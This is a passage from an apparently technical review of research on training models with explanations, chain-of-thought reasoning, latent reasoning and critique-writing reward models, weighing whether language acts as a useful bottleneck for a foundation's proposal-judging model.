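In all five tasks, Srivastava and colleagues also tested rules drawn from misleading evidence, usually created by swapping the best and worst attempts. Agents given these rules did worse, so the benefit can't come simply from adding text. But bad advice would hurt almost any learner. To find out whether words are a particularly good bottleneck, the researchers would have to compare them with another compact code that carries the same lessons.

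They did not try this, and they explain why it would be hard. A code without words becomes meaningful only after training on many versions of a task, whereas a language model has already learned to use words and can apply them to a single task. If that is the main advantage of words, it comes from the model's earlier training rather than from restricting what the agent can learn. The closest existing tests used arbitrary codes (Hu and colleagues) and sentence vectors (Jiang and colleagues). Both did worse than sentences when there were many instructions, which suggests that a good code needs parts that an agent can recombine.

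### Planning in words since 2025

*From Forecasting to Planning* (2025) trained a self-driving model in three ways: without text, with detailed descriptions of the scene, and with brief predictions of the car's own behavior. Neither kind of text significantly improved the model's planning or its predictions of future video frames. The model could still use the video directly, so the experiment tested the effect of adding words rather than of a strict bottleneck. The researchers limit their conclusion to this setting.

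A plan in words can also fail because the agent doesn't look far enough ahead. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), a language model that reasons one step at a time tends to choose whatever looks best at the moment. On two question-answering benchmarks, its accuracy fell rapidly as the questions required more steps. Keeping several promising paths open didn't prevent this, but accuracy fell more slowly when the agent judged each step by where it could lead.

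*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, describes a test of when agents should plan. Agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were as accurate as agents that reasoned before every action, and they used a third to half as many tokens. Both kinds of agent planned in words, so the result doesn't show whether words are better than some other form of planning. An experiment that compared the two would have to let both agents look equally far ahead, because otherwise the one that planned in words might do better simply by looking further.

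## Experiments that use explanations only during training

An explanation can help a model learn even if the model doesn't use it in later decisions. If the foundation's archive holds reviewers' written reasons as well as the results, the foundation could train a model to predict both the winner and the reasons, then ask it only for the winner. The reasons would be an auxiliary target in training, so they wouldn't limit what the model can use when it judges a new pair.

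Auxiliary targets helped Koh and colleagues' bird classifier but not Andreas and colleagues' system on its main tests. If an auxiliary target works as well as a language bottleneck, the improvement must have come from the knowledge in the text or from training on the extra task, not from the restriction.

### Predicting a description and then dropping it

Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, set out to separate these effects. Their model turns each picture into a vector of numbers and averages the vectors of the example pictures in each class. It then assigns a new picture to the class with the most similar average. During training, a second network also has to produce the description of the class from that average. The two networks learn together by minimizing

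loss on the class − λ Σ log g(w | c),

where c is the average vector for a class, w is a description of that class, g(w | c) is the probability that the second network gives to the description, and λ sets the weight of the language task. The second network can succeed only if the vectors record the features that people mention, such as shape and color. After training, the researchers discard it and the model classifies pictures without producing any words.

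They tried this on two tasks. In one, the model was given four artificial pictures that all showed the same spatial relation between two shapes, and had to decide whether another picture showed it too. In the other, it was given one photograph from each of five bird species and had to sort new photographs among them. None of the test species had appeared in training. Crowdworkers wrote the bird descriptions, and the model was given 20 per species, with no record of which photograph each one described.

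| Model | Artificial pictures | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Search over descriptions | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Descriptions as auxiliary target | 67.3% | 61.2% |

The middle row is the design of Andreas and colleagues, in which the model writes a description of each new class and bases its decisions on that description. The margins of error are about one point, so the two models that used language performed about equally on the artificial pictures. On the birds, the bottleneck made the model worse than one without language, while the auxiliary target improved it by three points.

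Mu and colleagues conclude that the earlier system probably succeeded because it learned to predict descriptions, and that deciding through them added nothing. They also explain why Andreas and colleagues had seen no benefit from an auxiliary target. Andreas and colleagues had used one network for the example pictures and another for the new picture, and the second overfitted because only the first had to predict descriptions. But Mu and colleagues tested only pictures and limit their conclusion to such tasks. The search over descriptions helped most in string editing, where the system could check 100 guesses against the examples, and an auxiliary target provides no way to do that.

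The bottleneck model did worst when descriptions were scarce. Mu and colleagues varied the number of descriptions per bird species from one to 60. The auxiliary-target model benefited from a small number and gained little beyond 20, while the bottleneck model needed far more to approach the performance of the model without language. The bottleneck model had to write a description for every new species, and when trained on few descriptions, it sometimes got the bird's coloring wrong. The auxiliary-target model wrote equally poor descriptions, but its decisions didn't depend on them.

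The prediction that a bottleneck helps most with little training data is about having few cases. Here the shortage was of text from which to learn to write, so this result is not clear evidence against the prediction. The describing network started with no knowledge of English, whereas a pretrained language model already writes fluently, so the foundation would have this problem to a much smaller degree.

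### Choosing among features that always occur together

Sometimes the training data cannot show which of several features matters. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) created this situation in *Tell me why!* for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent in a simulated room had to pick the odd one out of four objects. In training, the correct object differed from the rest in color, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

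Agents trained on rewards alone chose the object with the unique color 55% of the time, the one with the unique shape 24% and the one with the unique texture 15%. Color was the easiest of the three features to learn. During training, other agents also had to predict short sentences produced by a program, such as a statement that a choice was correct because of the object's unique shape. When the sentences mentioned only shape, these agents chose by shape in 88% of tests. When the sentences mentioned only texture, they chose by texture in 86%, and when the sentences mentioned only color, they chose by color in 96%. The agents never received the sentences as input, and the rewards were the same in every condition.

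The explanations therefore supplied a fact missing from the rewards. If winning proposals in the foundation's archive were longer and had better controls, reviewers' comments about controls could teach a model to look at controls, but comments praising thoroughness might teach it to rely on length. An auxiliary target moves a model toward whatever feature the explainer names, even if it is the wrong one.

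Lampinen and colleagues also tested tasks that agents couldn't solve using the easy features alone. The odd object differed from the others in only one feature, and that feature changed from room to room. In a two-dimensional world, agents trained with explanations picked the right object 91% of the time, and agents trained without them 62%. The agents without explanations had learned to use position and, to some extent, color, but hardly used shape or texture. In a three-dimensional world, the figures were 93% and 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

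In a harder version, the agent had to experiment to find out which single kind of difference earned a reward. It could change one property of one object in each of three practice trials. In the most difficult rooms, agents trained with explanations succeeded 91% of the time on the final trial, while agents trained without them did no better than chance.

Explanations made no difference when only position and color ever mattered, since agents learned those quickly anyway. They also didn't help when agents received them as input and didn't have to predict them. When agents received explanations and also had to predict them, the input interfered with learning, presumably because an agent can copy a sentence it has just received without learning anything about the objects.

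The researchers also trained agents to reconstruct the whole image. This gave the agents more information than the sentences did, but it wasn't an effective substitute. Practice at finding an object with a named property, such as being blue, barely helped either. The sentences worked because they picked out what mattered in the agent's situation. They came from fixed templates, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without words could probably have the same effect if they highlighted the same features. Each condition had only two to five training runs, though most of the differences are far too large for that to matter.

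### Labels and reasons as separate outputs

A large language model can write explanations in bulk, so auxiliary targets take little effort to produce. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answer training questions and explain its answers. They then trained a model with 220 million parameters to produce the label and the explanation as two separate tasks. A marker at the start of the input indicated which to produce, and training minimized the loss on the label plus λ times the loss on the explanation. In use, the smaller model produced only labels.

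For comparison, the researchers trained the same small model to write the reasons and then the label in a single output. The first two columns of the table are for tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and the second test is deliberately difficult.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | Commonsense questions | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
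| Reasons, then label, in one output | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Reasons and label as separate outputs | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Both versions learned from the same explanations, but only the one with separate outputs improved on every test. A small model that writes its reasons first can make a mistake in them and carry it into the label, which separate outputs avoid. The result applies to a model that writes poorly, and a larger model might gain from writing its reasons before it answers.

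With explanations, the model also needed fewer examples. Trained on an eighth of the e-SNLI examples, it did better than a label-only model trained on all of them. On the other three tests, it needed 75%, 25% and 20% fewer examples. However, each of its examples came with several sentences of text, so it had more to learn from than a label-only model given the same number of examples.

Part of the benefit could have come from having PaLM as a teacher, so Hsieh and colleagues also tested a version in which PaLM supplied the labels as well as the reasons. Adding the reasons still improved accuracy over PaLM's labels alone, by an average of 13 points on ANLI across three sizes of small model. Reasons from a weaker teacher with 20 billion parameters helped less, raising accuracy on the arithmetic problems by 0.4 points, compared with 2.9 for PaLM's. This pattern is more consistent with the reasons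 adding knowledge than with their acting as regularization. But the researchers didn't train a model on mismatched reasons, which would have tested the two possibilities directly.

Robot researchers have a practical reason to make the same separation, because a robot that writes several sentences before every movement is slow. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) uses reasoning dropout, which randomly leaves out reasoning steps during training. For each example, the researchers draw a number between zero and the total number of steps, remove that many, and train the model on the remaining reasoning followed by the action. With four steps, one example in five has no reasoning.

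The trained model can then act immediately or write out its reasoning first, depending on whether its output starts at the action marker or the reasoning marker. Comparing these two modes measures how writing affects the model's actions when it runs, because its training is the same in both. Comparing the model when it acts immediately with a robot that never trained on reasoning measures how the text affected learning. Most studies that compare a reasoning model with one that responds directly don't separate these two effects.

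*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) used a related form of dropout to expose a model to many combinations of reasoning types before choosing among them. For legged robot navigation, a dropout rate of 50% worked best. When the researchers added irrelevant reasoning about the weather, the method filtered it out of the training text.

### When explanations increase reliance on false cues

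A model can become more accurate while still relying on accidental patterns in its training data. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested for this reliance directly in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* Their main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the training data, a second sentence containing "sleeping" or "nobody" tends to be a contradiction, and one made up almost entirely of words from the first tends to follow from it. The researchers collected test cases in which these cues point to the wrong answer.

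Six models were trained on human-written explanations to give a label and then an explanation. Because each model gave the label first, its own explanation could not influence the label. Any change in the labels had to come from what the model learned in training.

The effect depended on the number of training examples, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. With few examples, explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust to false cues. With many, explanations tended to make models less robust on the misleading cases, except for the larger BART model. With explanations, the T5 models did worse at every training size on sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shared words. On a second task, answering commonsense questions, the results were mixed, and most improvements were about the size of the random variation.

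The benefit appears with scarce data and fades with more, as one would expect from regularization. The harm is harder to explain, because unneeded regularization might lower accuracy but shouldn't make a model rely more on accidental cues. Ross and colleagues don't identify the cause. They found that larger models within a family usually benefited more, and their largest model had only 774 million parameters, so the harm may not occur in current models.

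### Explanations that belong to another case

Ross and colleagues tested whether the explanations had to be relevant by shuffling them, so that each example came with another example's explanation. If the extra writing task helped only by preventing overfitting, the shuffled explanations should help too. The table shows the results for the larger BART model with 1,000 training examples. The second column gives results on sentences that people had edited to change the correct answer.

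| Training | Ordinary test | Edited sentences | Misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Change with matching explanations | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| Change with shuffled explanations | −0.6 | −2.1 | −2.5 |

Shuffling the explanations turned gains into losses on every test except the one designed to catch reliance on shared words, where shuffled explanations gave a slightly larger gain than matching ones. The label-only model scored 50% on that test, which is chance, so small changes there mean little. The losses on the ordinary test and on the misleading cues are within about one and a half standard errors of zero, so shuffled explanations may have been useless there rather than harmful.

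Lampinen and colleagues got a similar result with agents. Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms were no better than none. When explanations fitted the room but not the agent's latest action, agents learned more slowly in the basic task and learned nothing from them in the task with experiments.

Mu and colleagues' shuffled descriptions lowered accuracy on the artificial pictures, but on the birds, a model trained with them still did no worse than one trained without language. Descriptions with only the color words, or with only those words removed, helped less than the full text, so the model was using several kinds of feature. Scrambling the word order hardly mattered for the artificial pictures, even though their concepts were spatial relations. Apparently a list of the relevant shapes and colors was almost as useful there as a sentence.

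All three studies suggest that the explanations helped mainly through their content. An extra writing task may still act as regularization, but it seems to do so by steering the model toward relevant features, so someone has to know what those features are.

Even accurate explanations of the right case can lower accuracy. Ross and colleagues tested several kinds of human explanation on the commonsense questions. With 1,000 examples, reasons why the correct answer was right raised the larger BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points. Reasons why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and explanations that combined the two lowered it by 2.3. The harmful explanations were longer, but cutting them to the length of the helpful ones didn't help. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations work better when their topic is more closely related to the correct answer. In the foundation's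 case, the losing proposal's flaws are directly relevant to the verdict, so comments about them may be more useful than this result implies.

### Reasoning corrected by experts

*CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to the foundation's. Medical researchers reviewing the evidence on a question must first read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. The review in this study covered methods of establishing causes of death. A teacher model judged 3,833 abstracts without seeing the experts' decisions and wrote out its reasoning. For each of the 1,346 abstracts on which its judgment differed from the experts', an expert wrote a note on what was wrong with the reasoning.

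The researchers then trained a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model on different versions of this material. They tested it on 1,000 further abstracts, of which 166 were eligible for a full reading. "Verified" means that the training decision matched the experts' final decision.

| Training material | Eligible studies found (of 166) | Ineligible studies let through (of 834) |
|---|---|---|
| Verified decisions only | 151 | 106 |
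| Teacher's reasoning and teacher's decisions | 160 | 325 |
| Teacher's reasoning, verified decisions, 100 expert notes | 153 | 108 |
| The same with 500 notes | 160 | 137 |
| The same with all 1,346 notes | 160 | 119 |
| Reasoning written to fit verified decisions, 66 notes | 159 | 178 |

Every model in the table except the label-only one also wrote out its reasoning at test time. A difference between the label-only model and the others could therefore come from the training text, from the writing at test time, or from both.

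Agarwal and colleagues credit expert feedback with reducing the number of ineligible studies let through from 325 to 119. But the model that let through 325 had also learned from the teacher's decisions, about a third of which the experts rejected. A model trained on verified decisions and only 100 notes let through 108. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting the labels. The 100-note model performed almost exactly like the one trained on decisions alone, even though it had learned from thousands of pages' worth of reasoning.

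Training on the full set of notes may have helped. The model trained this way found nine more eligible studies than the label-only model, but it also let through 13 more ineligible ones. An expert who didn't know which model had made each mistake rated ten of those 13 as borderline. However, each model was trained only once, and their confidence intervals overlap for the share of eligible studies found. A label-only model with a more lenient cutoff might also have found more eligible studies while letting through a similar number of extra ineligible ones. Three frontier models with instructions but no training on the task found 153 to 156 eligible studies and let through 117 to 149 ineligible ones.

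In the last row of the table, the teacher saw the verified decision before it wrote its reasoning. The resulting model let through 178 ineligible studies, compared with 108 for the model whose teacher reasoned without the answer, although the two had similar numbers of expert notes. Agarwal and colleagues think that a teacher that knows the answer reasons backward from it instead of from the evidence. If the foundation asked a model to explain why each past winner had won, the explanations could be reasoned backward in the same way.

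Expert notes can also contain accidental patterns. Most of the notes overturned a decision to include a study, and the trained model learned to reconsider in that direction. It reversed its initial reasoning on 271 of the 834 ineligible studies and wrongly included only three of them. But the same tendency accounts for four of the six eligible studies it missed.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe an earlier screening system, Bio-SIEVE, whose developers trained one version to predict reviewers' reasons for excluding studies as well as their decisions. This version screened less accurately than one trained on decisions alone. The developers attributed this partly to reasons that depended on a study's full text, when the model was given only the abstract. The foundation would have the same problem if its reviewers' reasons drew on interviews with applicants that weren't included in the model's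 input.

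## Comparisons of answering with and without written reasoning

Training on explanations changes what a model learns, but researchers can also keep a trained model fixed and vary only whether it writes before it answers. They ask it the same questions twice, once telling it to answer immediately and once telling it to reason first, and compare the scores. The model has the question available both times, so information from the question can reach the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

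Many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on and off, which makes this comparison easy. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) uses the Qwen3 models, whose prompts for the two modes differ only by an empty thinking block. Users can't switch off the reasoning in some other models, such as OpenAI's o1, so researchers compare them with different models, and any gap in results may come from other differences between the models.

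### Large gains in mathematics and logic

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. On average, written reasoning raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with written reasoning and 56.1 without it.

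They also tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The table gives average accuracy. "Soft reasoning" covers murder mysteries, law school admission test questions and other problems that take more than a simple inference.

| Kind of question | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% |
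| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% |

The results of individual models differed from these averages. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about eight points on soft reasoning, while the small Qwen 2 7B lost five. Better models may be able to use written reasoning on a wider range of questions.

Most of the gain from written reasoning on knowledge questions also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. The equals sign is a rough marker of mathematics, since its presence also depends on whether the model wrote an equation.

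Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution to find out why reasoning helps with such problems. Suppose someone reports that 48 people came to a meeting, which overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to solve 1.2 × n = 48, and the execution gives n = 40. The researchers had models write their plans as short programs or logical formulas. Models that answered immediately after writing the plan got only a small part of the benefit of reasoning. They did much better when they worked through the plan step by step, and in most settings a Python interpreter or a theorem prover executed it better still.

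Written reasoning therefore helped mainly by letting the model carry out steps and keep track of the results, which a computer program can do without English. Sprague and colleagues also point out that written reasoning uses more computation than answering immediately, and that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount.

### What changed with reasoning-trained models

Developers have since trained models to reason before they answer, and reasoning helps these models on questions where it did not help earlier ones. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested two of them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy from 37.0% to 55.8% and InternS1's from 37.3% to 64.4%. The 14 models of 2024 averaged about 24% on GPQA with or without reasoning, roughly what guessing would give. But some GPQA questions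 involve calculation, and a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it has to answer without reasoning.

Caldarella and colleagues also tested five reasoning-trained models on questions about pictures. On AI2D, which asks about diagrams, reasoning raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points. On MathVerse, which asks mathematical questions about figures, it raised one model's accuracy from 26.2% to 52.8% and another's from 38.6% to 48.2%. The pattern found in 2024 largely held for these models.

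Large gains also occur outside mathematics. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "the plan the reviewer the director hired rejected won a prize". On hard questions about deeply nested sentences, Claude got 18.0% right without thinking and 58.8% with it. The reader has to match each noun with its verb in turn, so the task consists of steps that depend on one another even though it involves no calculation.

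Where a task has no such structure, the results vary. On commonsense questions, *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models recognize what a speaker meant, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the letters of a string, thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 and lowered Qwen3.6's accuracy at recognizing palindromes. *Entertain, then Cancel* reports that thinking makes models read "some" and "or" literally. Read literally, "some of the pilot studies failed" is true even if all of them failed. That reading is right in a logic exam, but someone who writes the sentence in a grant report probably means that not all of them failed.

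*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gives the foundation more reason to worry. It tested how four models judge sources, with thinking on and off. Sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with a plausible method, while sources with a specious method had almost no influence. Thinking changed neither result, so a proposal with impressive but meaningless figures might mislead a model judge as easily with thinking on as with it off.

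### Patterns that are hard to argue for

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which written reasoning lowers models' accuracy. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they think in words. Models did consistently worse with written reasoning on three of them.

One of these uses artificial grammars, which are hidden rules for making strings of letters. Each problem gives the model 15 strings that follow the rules, and the model must classify a new string as following them or not. In one problem the examples, here in alphabetical order, were DGBDC, DGQQR, DGQQUC, DGUMQQR, DGUMQR, DGUMUMR, DZGBDMR, DZZGR, FDMQQR, FDMQUQC, FDMUMR, FDMUXDC, FDQMUMR, FDQXDC and FDXDC. The new string, DGBDQC, follows the rules.

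There is a good clue in the pairs of neighboring letters. DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC all appear somewhere in the examples. The researchers made each wrong string by changing one letter of a valid one, which often creates an unfamiliar pair. If we change the B to an X, for example, we get GX, which no example contains. But familiar pairs don't prove that a string is valid, as the full rules show. One set of rules that produces all 15 examples works like a board game with four squares:

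| Square | Letters allowed next |
|---|---|
| Start | D (go to 1), F (go to 3) |
| 1 | Z (stay), G (go to 2) |
| 2 | Q (stay), U (go to 4), B (go to 3), R (finish) |
| 3 | D (go to 4) |
| 4 | Q (stay), M (go to 2), X (go to 3), C (finish) |

DGBDQC goes from square 1 to 2, 3 and 4, stays there for the Q and finishes with C. FDQR breaks the rules because R can't follow from square 4, even though FD, DQ and QR all appear in the examples.

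Words can express the pattern, but only after someone has worked out the whole table from 15 strings. The letter pairs are easier to use. QC appears in only one example, and GB, BD and DQ appear in two each. A judge could add up many such slight similarities, but none of them would be a convincing reason if written down. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o used a much simpler rule, that all the examples have seven letters, and rejected DGBDQC because it has six. In fact, only six of the 15 examples have seven letters.

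On 4,400 problems of this kind, GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant change. When GPT-4o was told to look at letter pairs, its score with reasoning rose to only 68.4%, so failing to think of the right clue was only part of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues also report that o1-preview scored 36 points lower than GPT-4o on a subset of the problems, but this compares two different models.

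### Faces and exceptions

In another task, models saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of features such as age, eye color and hair length. Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%.

The difficulty of describing differences between such similar faces can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also ran 100 problems in which the candidates' descriptions differed, where words should have been more useful, and GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% with written reasoning. The pictures remained in view throughout, so reasoning didn't remove any information about the faces, though it may have drawn the model toward features that were easy to mention.

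In the remaining task where reasoning hurt performance, the model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature, which the model could state as a simple rule, gave the correct group for eight of them. Each vehicle also had its own license plate, so the model could memorize the groups by plate. It went through the list repeatedly, with feedback after every answer, until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 passes when it answered immediately and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it leveled off at about eight correct answers out of ten, the same score the simple rule gives.

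Advocates of a language bottleneck hope that words will act as regularization by favoring a general rule over a list of special cases. That preference did harm here because the model was tested on the same ten vehicles it was learning from. With new vehicles, the memorized plates would be useless, and the simple rule would still be right 80% of the time if the pattern held. Liu and colleagues didn't test new vehicles, so their experiment shows that written reasoning can push a model toward simple rules, but not whether this improves judgment of new cases.

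Reasoning did no consistent harm on the other three tasks. In one, models chose the best of four apartments from 80 statements about each. When the best apartment was clearly better than the rest, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 81% to 95%. People do badly when they deliberate about such choices, plausibly because they can't remember all the statements, but a model can reread them and add up the advantages. The foundation's task resembles the apartment task if a proposal's merits are listed on the page and need weighing, but it is closer to the grammar task if success depends on many faint similarities to earlier projects.

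### Reasoning past the right answer

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. One explanation is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but adds chances to fail, so some intermediate length works best. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the decline to limits on how much a model can attend to at once.

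*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was correlated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that limiting the length of the reasoning helped. The correlation may arise simply because hard questions take longer. The improvement under the limit is better evidence that long reasoning does harm, because the questions stayed the same.

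Caldarella and colleagues looked for the moment when a model goes wrong by cutting off its reasoning after every step and making it answer from what it had written so far. They call it harmful overthinking when the model would have answered correctly at an earlier step but finishes with a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on GPQA and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Reasoning allowed | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
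|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| As much as the model chose | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Up to the first correct answer | 77.9% | 91.7% |

The last row requires the answer key, so no one could use this method in practice. It also credits lucky guesses, so a model that tried each of four options once would score 100%. Lucky guesses are less likely on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number up to 999, and the gap is even larger there. Some of the lost answers were therefore probably real solutions that the model reached and then abandoned.

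Stopping early was less successful when the method didn't use the answer key. The researchers stopped image-reading models once they had given the same answer at five consecutive steps. This cut the reasoning by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. In most of the harmful cases, the model had misread the picture or drawn an unsupported conclusion, while calculation mistakes were less common.

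### When overriding an association helps

Abandoning learned associations makes a model do worse on the grammar task, but it can improve other judgments. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to match lists of words with names or groups. For example, a model might choose "Ben" or "Julia" for each of several words about careers and families. It scored 1 if it gave every career word to Ben and every family word to Julia, 0 if its choices showed no pattern, and −1 if it reversed the stereotype.

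| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so reasoning may account for only part of that drop. The Claude row compares two modes of one model.

Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with associations unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word that tends to appear near unpleasant ones, such as "damage", while "restore" tends to appear near pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly weaken these associations in any of the models, so it apparently doesn't override associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it brings out values that developers trained into some models, which would explain why the effect depends on the developer. If they are right, reasoning would make the foundation's judge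 less partial to famous laboratories only if the judge had already learned that such partiality is wrong.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model can also work through intermediate steps without writing them. When it reasons in writing, it ends each step by choosing one token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A model that reasons in vectors can instead carry its internal numbers directly into the next step. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of such methods, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning uses many tokens for grammar and continuity and loses fine detail at each choice of a word. Vectors avoid both problems, but people can't read them.

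These arguments suggest that reasoning in words has an advantage, but establishing one requires a controlled comparison. It would train the same model on the same problems to answer immediately, to reason in words, and to reason in vectors for the same number of steps as in words. If the two kinds of reasoning did equally well, the gain over immediate answers would have to come from the extra computation. If words did better, their coarseness might be an advantage. A model that writes "40" discards any small error in its internal estimate, whereas a vector can carry the error forward. Jiang and colleagues' agents learned more from sentences than from vectors with the same information. However, another network had fixed those vectors in advance, whereas a model that reasons in vectors can learn its own.

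### Why a gain is not evidence for restriction

Turning written reasoning on or off in a trained model doesn't change its weights, so the reasoning can't improve answers by reducing overfitting during training. It could still draw attention away from a misleading cue, but the largest gains are in mathematics, logic and nested sentences, where extra sequential computation should help most.

A more direct test of restriction is to have the model answer from its written reasoning alone, without access to the question. In Viteri and colleagues' comparison on school mathematics, the version given only its reasoning did worse than the version also given the question. Written reasoning can therefore improve an answer even if restricting the model to that reasoning makes the answer worse.

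The tasks where written reasoning did harm aren't clear evidence against a bottleneck either, because the models could still see every string and face when they answered. They wrote a poor argument and then followed it. To separate the effects, the foundation would need to test four versions of its judge: one that answers immediately, one that takes a majority vote over many immediate answers using the same total compute, one that reasons with the proposals in view, and one whose final step sees only the reasoning. The results would suggest that leaving information out had improved the judgment only if the fourth version did better than the third.

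## Comparisons of scoring models that write critiques with those that do not

Developers of language models have built many judges like the foundation's. To train a chatbot on human preferences, they train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human rater. Some reward models output only a number, while others write a critique before they give a verdict. If writing acts as regularization, the models that write critiques should do worse than the others at judging pairs of answers from the source they were trained on, and better on pairs from other sources.

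### How each kind learns

To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number r for each answer. They train it on pairs of answers for which people have stated a preference. The Bradley-Terry formula, first published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

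P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

If proposal A scores 1.5 and proposal B scores 0.5, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. The loss is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B won, so an unexpected result changes the model more.

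A generative reward model keeps its ordinary output layer. It reads the prompt and both answers, writes a critique, and ends with "A", "B" or a written score. Developers can train it on existing critiques, or have it write several critiques for each pair and reinforce those that reach the correct verdict. The answers remain in the model's context when it gives its verdict, so the verdict can depend on them directly as well as on the critique.

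The two kinds of model differ in several ways besides whether they write critiques. A scalar model, which writes none, usually scores each answer alone, while a generative one is given the answers side by side. Developers also often take the majority verdict from many critiques.

### Separating the critique from the vote

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained several judges from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model. One output a scalar score, one answered with a single token, and one wrote critiques and took a majority vote over 32 of them. After training on general chatbot answers, all three judged about 73% to 74% of pairs correctly when the pairs were like those in the training data. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs from other sources, the critique writer got 81.9% right and the single-token judge 78.9%.

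Voting across several critiques accounted for 3.8 points of the score of the judge that wrote critiques. With a single critique, it would have scored about 78%, no better than the judge that wrote none.

A second experiment, with training data from mathematics, code and logic, showed a clearer reversal. The scalar model got about 94% of familiar pairs right, and the critique-writing model got 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model did worse than chance, the single-token judge got 70.8%, and the critique-writing model got 87.2%. Voting added about five points on RewardBench, too little to explain the critique-writing model's lead. But the original Llama model, with no training as a judge, already got 76.6% of the reasoning questions right when it wrote critiques, so part of that lead probably came from an ability the model had before training.

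Judges that wrote critiques didn't always do well on unfamiliar data. Mahan and colleagues trained another version of their judge on critiques written by a model that already knew the correct verdicts. This version matched the best critique-writing judge on familiar pairs but did worse than the original Llama model on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that these critiques were too unlike what the judge would have written itself. In the medical screening study, training on reasoning written to fit known decisions also produced a less accurate model.

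### The same reversal without a critique

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal between judges that write no critiques. Their plain generative judge reads both answers and outputs only "A" or "B". The judges in the table have eight billion parameters and were trained on the same 400,000 pairs.

| Judge | Familiar pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3% | 74.1% |
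| Scalar, with text generation as auxiliary target | 72.7% | 77.4% |
| Generative, single token | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

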